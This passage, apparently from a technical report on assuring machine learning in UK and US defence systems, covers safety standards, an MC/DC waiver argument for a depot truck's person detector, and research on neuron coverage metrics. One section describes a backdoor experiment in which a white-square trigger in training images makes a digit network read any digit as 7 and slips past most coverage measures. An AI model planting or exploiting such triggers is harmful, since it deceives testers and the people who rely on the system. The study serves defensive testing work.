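Developers must justify every framework or library they use to build an algorithm, and must check its output. When a supplier relies on third-party software, including open-source software, the MOD must require a compelling argument that this has not undermined confidence in the AI. The MOD recognises that such software can be hard to assure to the same degree as software written for the project.

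The Ministry of Defence says traditional assurance methods should continue, with extra requirements for whatever is new about AI. If imprecise requirements, lost traceability or unpredictable behaviour leave too much risk, the project must not use AI. The policy thus accommodates the other three positions (keeping conventional rules, adding new ones and prohibiting AI), and the project's safety argument determines which applies.

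Evidence from civil projects doesn't automatically apply to military ones. If the MOD buys an autonomous machine designed for civilian use, the project must identify how military conditions differ and test the AI under them. A detector that recognises pedestrians in high-visibility jackets may miss soldiers in camouflage, and an adversary may try to deceive it. Learning assurance from civil aviation could supply much of the method for a military aircraft, but a civil data set would provide little evidence about either problem. The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

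### The American level of rigour

American defence procurement starts from a table. MIL-STD-882E sorts software by how much control it has over a hazard. Autonomous software can cause a mishap before anything else has a chance to intervene. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. With redundant fault-tolerant software, something else must complete the command, and independent mechanisms guard against each hazard. Influential software only informs an operator's decisions. The engineer combines the category with the severity of the worst mishap to get the software criticality index, in which 1 is the strictest:

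| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Code analysis is not required at index 2, and design analysis is not required at index 3 either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. The *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* details the individual tasks, which each programme can tailor.

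If a network detects people and can stop a truck by itself, a missed detection could kill somebody. The software then has index 1, so the team must analyse its code, even though the code reveals little about what the weights will do. If the designers add enough independent protection to move the software into the redundant category, the index becomes 2 and the team no longer has to analyse the code. As with the two runway-sign networks, the team changes the architecture to avoid an analysis that a network cannot pass. The change may well make the truck safer, but the team learns nothing more about the network.

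The American system also treats missing work differently. A British contractor who wants to omit a task argues that the omission does no harm. Under MIL-STD-882E, incomplete tasks at index 1 count as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. This discloses the missing work more openly than a weak argument for equivalence would. But an official who accepts the risk doesn't learn how large it is, because the "high" rating is based on the missing tasks, not on a measured failure rate.

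A British project can use the American standard MIL-STD-882E within its own safety case, because Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has an annex on adopting that standard.

American engineers are also short of guidance. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a slide deck on Army aviation, lists AI, faster procurement and continuous software delivery among the changes that affect policy but lack detailed guidance. It also warns that the Army is losing institutional knowledge. The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2023), a safety guide for uncrewed systems, has sections on safe machine learning and on assuring autonomous systems.

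### Guidance on what to argue

A project team can base its safety argument on existing templates. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set for autonomous systems with ML components, under a contract from Dstl, the MOD's research laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis and an architecture in which a safety monitor supervises at least one ML element. A team can use the architecture template to argue in its safety case that the ML is kept within limits, which is one of several possible arguments.

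For the model itself, researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It divides the work into six stages and supplies a pattern for the part of the safety case that each stage supports. For a self-driving truck in a military depot, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the team does | Example for the truck's person detector |
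|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Derives the component's safety role from the hazards of the whole system | Detect anyone in the truck's path early enough to stop |
| Safety requirements | Turns that role into requirements that testers can measure | A maximum rate of missed people, in rain and low sun as well as in good light |
| Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Images of people who are kneeling, carrying loads or wearing camouflage |
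| Model learning | Chooses and trains a model, and justifies the choices | A record of the designs tried and their results |
| Model verification | Tests the model independently of its developers | Results on images that the developers have never seen |
| Model deployment | Integrates the model and checks it in the real system | A log of errors, and a warning when conditions leave the tested range |

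ML arguments often need the most work in connecting the first two stages. "Detect anyone in the path early enough" is a requirement on the truck. To derive an error rate for the model from it, the team has to consider the truck's speed, its braking distance, how many images the camera will take of each person and how strongly errors in successive images are correlated. If the team gets this step wrong, a model can meet its requirement on every test and still be unsafe.

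AMLAS leaves the acceptable error rate to the project. It covers much the same material as learning assurance in aviation, but the project team uses that material to support a claim about one system, whereas an aviation authority would treat it as a list of objectives for every applicant. JSP 936 has adopted some of the same research. Its four criteria for data (relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy) are the same as those in AMLAS.

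The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes SCSC-153B, a set of assurance objectives for autonomous systems. The objectives are grouped under computation, architecture and the platform that carries the system, such as a vehicle. Their scope is wider than that of AMLAS, which concentrates on the ML component, and the January 2022 version includes a mapping between the two. After projects had tried the previous version, the editors clarified terms such as "variant", found one platform objective unnecessary and extended the discussion of fourteen others. Voluntary guidance can change quickly in response to experience, but a supplier has no duty to follow it unless the contract says so.

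### An argument for waiving MC/DC

Suppose the contract for the depot truck requires 100% MC/DC for all software involved in stopping for people. A neural network searches camera images for people, and a conventional program applies the brakes. The contractor asks to exempt the neural network.

The request should exempt only the trained model and the code that lists its layers from MC/DC. Testers would still measure MC/DC for the braking program, the inference code, and the input and output processing, because people wrote the decisions in those parts and can trace them to requirements.

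The contractor then has to show that the exemption removes no useful evidence. As with the pump controller, the same code can run safe or dangerous weights, and any measurement of the code's structure would be the same for both. Achieving 100% coverage would therefore give an assessor little reason to trust the detector, and omitting the measurement would lose little evidence. The contractor has a good case under the 2007 test for dropping a requirement.

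This doesn't make the detector safe. In ordinary code, MC/DC helps to show several things about a program, and the contractor has to offer evidence about each of them for the model:

| What MC/DC helps to show in ordinary code | Evidence offered for the model | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests exercise the logic | Independent test images spread over lighting, weather, posture and distance | Somebody has to choose the categories |
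| Each condition affects the outcome | Pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the same scene with and without a person | The result holds only for the pairs tested |
| The code has no unintended functions | Tests outside the intended conditions, and an investigation of false detections | No number of tests can rule out such a function |

The evidence in the first row can require a lot of testing. Five kinds of lighting, four of weather, six postures and five distances make 600 combinations. To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 independent images per combination without a miss, or 180,000 images in total. A real detector will miss some people, which raises the number. The contractor would probably test the more dangerous combinations thoroughly and the others lightly, and would have to defend that choice.

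The evidence in the last row leaves a gap that more money cannot close. Menon and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for an uncertainty or lack of information that reduces confidence in a safety claim. They regard such deficits as almost inevitable, and accept one if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the benefit. That reasoning suits a case where another year of testing would add very little, but it doesn't apply here because measuring MC/DC on the model would be cheap but useless, and no known method would show that the network has no unintended function.

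The contractor has therefore justified leaving out the measurement but not the deficit. The remaining option is to make the deficit matter less, for example by limiting the truck to walking pace and fitting a laser scanner that stops it for any nearby object, whether or not the network recognises a person. Under the guidance that Menon and colleagues describe, managers would have to decide whether such changes to the truck's design are acceptable or whether to end the project.

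### Bias, assessors and thresholds

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to succeed, so they may look for evidence that supports their claim and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had missed serious dangers in its design. The failure did not involve software, but the temptation to settle for supporting evidence is at least as strong with a trained model, which may already have given thousands of correct answers.

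Menon and colleagues require the developer to search for counter-evidence, present that search, and assess how any counter-evidence affects the argument. For the truck, a separate team might spend a month looking for people the detector misses. This is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on the contractor's willingness to publish bad results and on the team's imagination. If nobody has thought of people lying on the ground, the team won't test whether the detector misses them.

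An MC/DC rule is less vulnerable to this kind of bias because a tool checks whether the tests have shown the effect of each condition, and the result doesn't depend on who wants the project to succeed. For a trained model, however, the coverage figure is reliable mainly because it has little to do with whether the model is safe.

Whether a safety argument is accepted also depends on who assesses it. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires an evaluation by a body independent of the design organisation, with expertise in the safety of programmable elements. An assessor with long experience of flight software may not know how easily images from one journey can end up in both the training and test sets, while a machine learning specialist may not recognise a poor hazard analysis. When the MOD issued JSP 936, it had no set competency profiles for AI roles. Different assessors could therefore reach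 different verdicts on the same truck, and a supplier has no reliable way to predict which arguments will be accepted.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough. The Ministry of Defence states in JSP 936 that it will not provide a scale of dependability. It requires confidence in proportion to how far people rely on the system, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. IEC 61508 at least gives a range of failure probabilities for each SIL.

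The directive does suggest one benchmark, which is the risk posed by the person or older system that the AI replaces. The project may be able to argue that the AI adds no risk compared with that. This is intuitive but hard to demonstrate for rare accidents. If human drivers at the depots hit somebody once every two million kilometres, the MOD would need about six million kilometres without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the truck is no worse. A hundred trucks each driving 20,000 kilometres a year would take three years to cover that distance, and any significant retraining could mean starting again.

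These problems are a reason to settle more of the argument before work begins. According to the code of practice for munitions, one of the two requirements that projects most often overlook is to agree, before the contract, how much safety evidence the supplier will provide and how detailed it will be. Without this agreement, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. For an ML component, the agreement could fix the operating conditions, the maximum miss rate, the independent team that will look for failures and the results that would make the MOD reject the model. The supplier could still argue for dropping MC/DC, but couldn't choose the substitute evidence after seeing which tests the model had passed.

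## Whether structural coverage says anything about a trained network

The contractor who asked to exempt the truck's detector from MC/DC argued that its coverage would be the same whether its weights were safe or dangerous. A network small enough to work through by hand shows why, and also shows how much the result depends on the way the programmer writes the code.

### Full coverage from one test

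Suppose two sensors measure the same pressure, and a small network reports how far apart their readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are. It has two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and an output, *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The sensor with the higher reading activates one neuron, and the other neuron stays at zero. In the program, both neurons use the same activation routine, which has a single decision. It returns the input if the input is above zero and returns zero otherwise.

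A tester tries the readings (3, 1). The first call to the routine receives 2 and returns 2, and the second receives −2 and returns 0. The output is 2, which is correct. The routine's decision has come out both true and false, which satisfies MC/DC because the decision contains only one condition. The rest of the code only multiplies and adds, so this one test achieves full MC/DC of the inference code.

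Suppose training had set one weight to 0.1 instead of 1, so that *h*₂ = max(0, 0.1*x*₂ − *x*₁). For the readings (3, 1), the second call receives −2.9 and still returns 0, so the test passes, again with full coverage. For (1, 3), both neurons stay at zero, so the network outputs a difference of 0 although the readings differ by 2.

A tester working from the requirement would probably try a case in which the second sensor reads higher. If the tester forgot, the coverage measurement would show nothing missing.

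The result changes if a code generator writes a separate branch for each neuron. The readings (3, 1) then make the first decision only true and the second only false. Full coverage also requires an input that activates *h*₂, and the obvious one, (1, 3), exposes the fault. Another programmer might use the processor's built-in maximum instruction, which leaves no decision to cover. MC/DC therefore requires two tests for the program with separate branches, one for the program with a shared routine and none for the program without branches, although all three compute the same function.

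Full branch coverage can miss faults even when the code has a separate branch for each neuron. With *n* neurons, such a program has 2*n* branch outcomes, and two tests can cover them all if the second reverses the state of every neuron. But the neurons can form up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive, and the network applies a different formula in each. Suppose a network should report the higher of two readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but computes *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, where *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂). The tests (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both correctly give 3, and together they cover all four branch outcomes. Neither test activates both neurons, so they miss the fault that makes the readings (3, 3) give 6 instead of 3.

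*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on eight networks, the smallest with 478 neurons. A network of that size has 956 branch outcomes, two per neuron, but the number of possible combinations of those outcomes has 144 digits. Ordinary programs also have far more paths than branches, but programmers can keep unrelated decisions separate, whereas in a fully connected network every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

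### Neuron coverage

Researchers responded by measuring coverage of the network itself. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. It resembles statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. In the sensor network, with a threshold of zero, the readings (3, 1) cover *h*₁ but not *h*₂, however the programmer has written the activation routine.

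Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with line coverage of the Python code on ten randomly chosen test inputs, and judged neuron coverage a much better measure of test thoroughness. Even all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three networks for recognizing them. This shows that neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than line coverage, but a measure that is hard to satisfy may still have little to do with faults.

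The threshold is an obvious weakness. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, found that the outputs of different neurons are distributed very differently, so one threshold does not suit them all. If a neuron's output never rises above 0.4, no test can cover it at a threshold of 0.5. They proposed finer measures, several of which use the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data:

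| Measure | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron's output above a fixed threshold |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Reach each of *k* equal sections of the neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron above and below its training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push each neuron above its training range |
| Top-*k* coverage | Make each neuron one of the *k* most active in its layer |

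### MC/DC translated into neurons

None of these measures captures how one neuron affects another. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes four criteria that do. They treat a neuron as a decision and the previous-layer neurons that feed it as its conditions. As in MC/DC, a pair of tests must show that one condition and the decision change together.

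A true-or-false condition can change in only one way, but a neuron can either switch between active and inactive or change its value without switching. This gives four combinations:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches, while no other neuron in its layer does | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes in value, while no neuron in its layer switches | Switches |
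| Sign-value | Switches, while no other neuron in its layer does | Changes markedly in value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes in value, while no neuron in its layer switches | Changes markedly in value without switching |

The developer decides how large a change in value must be to count. Coverage is the share of connected pairs of neurons for which the test set contains a suitable pair of inputs. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each already have 10,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that sign-sign coverage is at least as demanding as neuron coverage, because a neuron that never becomes active can never switch.

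Sign-sign coverage is the closest of the four to MC/DC, but it is looser. In the pump controller's MC/DC tests, the other conditions stay the same, whereas under sign-sign coverage the other neurons may change in value as long as they don't switch on or off. In the paper's example, a condition neuron switches off and so does the decision neuron, so the pair counts as covered. With the example's weights, however, switching off the condition neuron lowers the decision neuron only from 0.8 to 0, at which it would still count as active. It falls to −14 because another neuron, with a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2, so the pair is counted as showing the effect of a neuron that didn't cause the switch.

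### The first experiments

Sun and colleagues generated tests using the fact that a network of this kind is linear as long as its pattern of active neurons stays the same. A linear-programming solver can then find the smallest change to an image that produces the required switch. For larger networks, they searched along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image has the most effect. They counted a test as a failure if the network gave the altered image a different label from the nearly identical original, which makes the altered image an adversarial example.

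On ten fully connected networks for MNIST digits, each at least 97% accurate, the generated tests achieved 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained adversarial examples. On a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, coverage exceeded 90%, and an average of 84.36% of the tests were adversarial. For VGG16, a large image network, the researchers sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups, and the adversarial share ranged from 10.5% to 14.6%, depending on group size.

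These results show that the method finds adversarial examples, but not that the coverage figure reflects a network's quality. The researchers also measured sign-sign coverage of 99.7% for a network with 14,208 hidden neurons and 100% for a much weaker one with 1,536. The share of adversarial examples did separate the two networks, at about 1.5% for the larger and 7% for the smaller.

Another of their experiments better supports the criteria. The researchers gave each of the ten MNIST networks only images of zeros, then added the other digits one at a time. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% in every network with zeros alone, while sign-sign coverage started low and rose steadily as the images became more varied. A tester whose test set lacked nine of the ten digits would have noticed the gap from sign-sign coverage but probably not from neuron coverage.

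### Measuring the same networks in different ways

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured all of these criteria with one tool. The team included researchers at NASA's Ames centre. They tested three small digit networks (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5), an image classifier called ResNet20, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line from an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The ordinary test sets produced these results:

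| Network | Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Sign-sign | Value-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 24% | 6% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 91% | 59% | 44% | 67% |
| LeNet-5 | 96% | 67% | 11% | 15% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 14% | 25% | 99.6% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 68% | 53% | 28% | 47% |

Raising the threshold cuts ResNet20's neuron coverage from 100% to 14% on the same images. LeNet-5 is the most accurate of the three digit networks but has by far the lowest value-value coverage. Usman and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the low figures for TinyTaxiNet are a sign that its test set may not have exercised the network enough, but they offer no evidence that the uncovered parts contain faults. A buyer setting a pass mark in a contract would have no basis for choosing the coverage measure or the percentage.

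Their experiment most relevant to safety concerns a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the model. They added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, so that the network learned to read any digit with the square as a 7. The network was 98.63% accurate on clean test images but 10.38% on images with the square. Structural coverage should help to reveal unintended functions of this kind.

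The researchers then took sets of 1,000 clean images and replaced up to a tenth of them with images containing the square. Neither neuron coverage nor any of the four MC/DC-inspired criteria detected the new behaviour. Value-value coverage was already 100% on the clean images, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed the backdoor. Sign-sign coverage was 0% throughout, probably because the researchers grouped neurons into whole feature maps, whose neurons rarely all switch together.

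Five of the fourteen measures did rise, including boundary and strong activation coverage, which respond to unusually high outputs. That counts in their favour, but someone had to supply the images with the square. A tester who didn't know about the backdoor would have learned from low boundary coverage only that some neurons' outputs had never left the range seen in training. On the ordinary test sets, that was true of most neurons in every network.

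### Evidence that coverage misleads

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that earlier studies had probably found adversarial examples because they searched for small changes that make a network err, not because they achieved high coverage. The team found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. Such a search will therefore find adversarial examples anywhere in that space.

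Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They modified two standard methods of attacking networks so that the methods would also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. The eight networks covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering angles for a self-driving car. The team then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three qualities that a good test suite should have:

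| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A tester can raise coverage without improving the tests. In one example, researchers took 30 images of each digit and altered them to increase neuron coverage, which rose by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8, the digit that already activated the most neurons. The altered images therefore exercised a narrower range of the network's behaviour despite their higher coverage.

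The negative correlations with defects may partly reflect the method, because an attack that has to raise coverage as well as fool the network may do worse at fooling it simply because it has two goals. Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined suites from two existing tools designed to raise coverage, DeepXplore and DeepTest, and again found no strong positive correlation with defects. Many of those tools' driving images had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't conclude that it is useless.

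### Replies from the defenders

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided tests with tests that follow the network's gradient. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that the coverage-guided methods were less effective at finding defects. It also showed that retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found. The two methods seem to find different weaknesses, so developers have some reason to use both. This supports using coverage to generate additional tests, but not treating a coverage percentage as evidence that testing is complete.

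Another reply, from Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, is that critics expect the wrong thing of coverage, which is a different property from the ability to reveal faults. A test suite of rare cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour uncovered. Kim and colleagues also object that researchers have evaluated coverage criteria almost entirely on adversarial examples, whereas developers count coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings as faults too.

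Kim and colleagues suggest comparing test sets using mutants, which are copies of a model with a typical developer's mistake deliberately added. In a trial with 101 mutants, the CIFAR-10 test set detected 44. A version of the set with small changes to the images that left the original model's answers intact detected 46. The earlier study they were criticising had treated such images as weaker tests. A difference of two mutants doesn't show which set is better, but it casts doubt on that ranking.

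The objection about adversarial examples is fair, because a pedestrian detector is more likely to miss somebody in ordinary fog than to receive an image that a solver has altered pixel by pixel. But accepting the objection leaves less evidence for the coverage criteria, since most of the positive results came from adversarial examples too.

### Newer measures and language models

Kim and colleagues direct most of their criticism at neural coverage (NLC), which another team introduced in 2023. NLC has no threshold. It measures how much the neurons' outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together, then sums the results across layers. For a single neuron, this is the variance of its outputs.

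The variance can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the final figure is 62.5 instead of 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times, the lowest result for one network was 10.42% below the highest. In the networks they studied, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total.

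MC/DC has neither of these faults, since an extra test can never lower it and the order of the tests makes no difference. Testers can also stop measuring when they reach 100%. NLC has no upper limit, so an assessor could use it, with some care, to compare two test suites, but not to decide that either is sufficient.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to language models, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA-2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 slightly altered ones. Some alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged, while others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong.

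If coverage responds to errors, alterations that cause errors should raise it noticeably more than harmless ones, but the average difference was only 0.32%. In models of the same type as LLaMA-2, boundary coverage rose by 0.216 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with harmless alterations and by 0.221 with those that cause errors. The difference was statistically significant for many measures, so coverage responds to errors, but far too weakly to help a tester find them.

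The measures tracked variety better. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage ranked the test suites in the expected order of diversity, and in 30 of 33 it rose as the suites became better balanced between categories. The diversity result depends on the assumption that a suite built from slightly altered copies of a few examples must be less diverse than the original. Kim and colleagues dispute this, and showed that 100 well-chosen images can preserve most of the diversity of a full test set. Even so, the result fits the earlier experiment with digits, in which sign-sign coverage rose as the images became more varied.

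Researchers have proposed coverage criteria faster than they have gathered evidence for them. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists new criteria from 2017 to 2024 and still treats the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### MC/DC's record on ordinary code

It would be unfair to demand more of neuron coverage than of MC/DC. As a small check of MC/DC, the table lists nine mistakes a programmer might make in the pump controller's decision, *(A and B) or C*, and shows which of the four MC/DC tests from the earlier example would expose each one. The test names give the values of A, B and C in order, using T for true and F for false.

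| Mistake | What the program computes | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "And" becomes "or" | *A or B or C* | FTF |
| "Or" becomes "and" | *A and B and C* | TTF |
| A reversed | *(not A and B) or C* | TTF |
| B reversed | *(A and not B) or C* | TTF |
| C reversed | *(A and B) or not C* | FTF |
| A left out | *B or C* | FTF |
| B left out | *A or C* | TFF |
| C left out | *A and B* | TFT |
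| Bracket misplaced | *A and (B or C)* | None |

The tests expose eight of the nine. They catch so many because a programmer can get a short logical expression wrong in only a few likely ways, and because each pair of tests shows the effect of one condition. A weight, however, can be wrong by any amount. For example, if the sensor network's second neuron is max(0, *ax*₁ + *bx*₂), the readings (3, 1) give the right answer whenever 3*a* + *b* is zero or less, which is true of half of all possible pairs of weights.

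The example of nine invented mistakes in one expression does not measure how well MC/DC performs in real projects. Broader evidence on conventional code is less favourable. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their results with a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. Kim and colleagues write that no theory guarantees that a stricter criterion will find more faults than a weaker one it includes, and that experiments have not settled the question. MC/DC includes decision coverage, so the step from DAL B to DAL A in aviation rests partly on engineering judgement.

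A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence for ordinary software as well. The clearest difference between ordinary code and a trained network is what an engineer can do about a gap. In ordinary code, a programmer can check an unreached branch against the requirements. Usman and colleagues describe a neuron that no test had activated, which they say could mean either that the network doesn't need it or that the tests are inadequate. An engineer could remove the neuron and see whether the accuracy changes, but has no requirement to check it against.

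### Decision trees

Some trained models are decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple comparisons, and training sets both the comparisons and their thresholds. A tree trained on a pump's maintenance records might first check whether the pressure is above 16 bar. If it is, the tree checks whether the relief valve is less than a fifth open. If the pressure is 16 bar or lower, it checks whether the vibration exceeds a certain level. Each of the four routes ends in "stop" or "run".

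When a code generator turns this tree into nested "if" statements, the learned logic becomes ordinary branches and MC/DC applies directly. Each decision contains one condition, so MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage, which four tests achieve. If the tests miss the path for low pressure and high vibration, the coverage report shows the gap in terms a pump engineer understands, and the engineer can check whether stopping the pump is right under those conditions.

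This advantage also depends on how the programmer writes the code. Many programs store a tree as a table of limits and use one loop to step through it. A single test with high pressure and an open valve makes the loop's comparison true and then false, which covers the code completely but leaves half the tree unvisited. An assessor who wants MC/DC to show how thoroughly a tree has been tested should require explicit branches or measure coverage of the table's entries.

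Even then, MC/DC doesn't check the learned limits. A tree that stops the pump above 18 bar instead of 16 has the same branches, and tests at 10 and 25 bar cover both equally well. The tester needs boundary values from the requirement, as with any program. Large collections of trees that vote on the answer bring back the problem of combinations, because testers can cover every branch of 500 trees but see only a tiny fraction of the ways the trees can vote.

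Decision trees are better suited to a few meaningful measurements than to raw images. Salay and Czarnecki observe that models usually become less interpretable as they gain expressive power. A developer who can solve the problem with a small tree therefore has a strong reason to use one, but a small tree is unlikely to be an option for a pedestrian detector.

### Covering the input domain

Testers can measure how much of the input range they have tried, even for models that nobody can read. The sensor network's requirement suggests three cases: the first sensor reads higher, the second reads higher, or they agree. One test from each case exposes the faulty weight, however the programmer wrote the activation routine.

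*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues for judging tests by the variety of their inputs. It contends that neuron coverage does not fully exercise the logic a network has learned, and that coverage methods wrongly assume that inputs which exercise the same part of a program will behave alike. An adversarial example and its original can look almost identical and still receive different labels. The paper also notes that researchers have validated coverage criteria largely on artificial inputs, which provides little evidence about faults that natural images would reveal.

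The depot truck's 600 combinations of lighting, weather, posture and distance are an example of dividing up the input domain. When testing every combination is impractical, testers can borrow a method from conventional software and require only that every pair of values from different factors appear together in at least one test. For the truck, 30 well-chosen scenes cover every pair. They would include a kneeling person in rain, a kneeling person in low sun, and rain with low sun, but not necessarily all three together. If the detector fails only when all three are present, the scenes may miss the fault. Thirty scenes would also be far too few to establish a miss rate.

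Kim and colleagues describe a measure called input domain coverage that depends less on people's choice of categories. A second neural network compresses each image into a small set of features, and the tester checks which combinations of those features the test set contains. They report that the measure correlates strongly with fault detection and complements measures based on the network's internals. But the second network learns its features from data, so if its training images contain nobody in a wheelchair, it may have no feature that would reveal the omission.

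Domain coverage has practical advantages for certification. The buyer and supplier can agree on the categories before anyone trains a model, and an assessor can understand a report that the tests contain no kneeling people at night. Domain coverage also stays valid after retraining, because it depends only on the test set. Neuron coverage and the MC/DC-inspired criteria depend on the weights, so a developer must remeasure them for each new model.

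However, domain coverage does not replace structural coverage in the search for unintended functions. The backdoored digit network would have passed tests on every digit, in many styles of handwriting and at any size, unless a tester had thought to include a white square in the corner as a test category.

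## Whether a restricted language can be defined for machine learning

A language subset excludes features that cause mistakes or prevent analysis, so it applies while code is being written, whereas coverage is measured on code that already exists. ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts such rules for an ML component's libraries but calls them "very difficult" for the model itself. Engineers could still restrict the language of the inference code, the language of the tools that train and convert the model, and the format of the file that describes the model.

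### Audits of driving software

Tabani and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, measured Baidu's automated-driving framework, Apollo, against many of the standard's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. They expected problems because automated-driving software is larger and more complex than other software in a car, and because much of it comes from the mainstream market, where programmers had no safety standard in mind. Camara, Adams and Givigi (2026), in *From Leaderboard to Deployment*, summarise the result as significant gaps in compliance, particularly in modules that rely on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors (GPUs).

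Those gaps may partly reflect where the code came from. In a later study, *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024) checked the design of Apollo's perception system, rather than its code, against 58 safety requirements and found that it met 38. The design met all the requirements for conventional software, so the 20 it failed all concerned machine learning. The two results are compatible, because conventional software with a sound design can still break the coding rules.

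A smaller audit shows what such rules catch. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran Polyspace, a commercial checking tool, on the C and C++ source code of the object detector YOLO. Their partners had used YOLO in an early prototype of a speed controller for a golf buggy. The tool reported these potential faults, among others:

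| Potential fault | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| The program releases memory without checking that it may do so | The network loads wrong but plausible weights |
| Text-handling code breaks a mandatory MISRA C rule | A corrupted settings file causes undefined behaviour |
| The program leaves files open and never releases some memory | Crashes or corrupted data |
| Two activities use the same image buffer at once | The detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there |
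| The training code may divide by zero | Training crashes |

The first fault is the most worrying for a neural network, because wrong weights look much like right ones. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that it is hard to predict how one bad value in an array will affect a network's output, because the network may or may not be sensitive to it. They did not trace which of the faults would affect detection, and the conflict over the image buffer was in a demonstration program. But a programmer could fix every fault in the table without understanding the network's weights.

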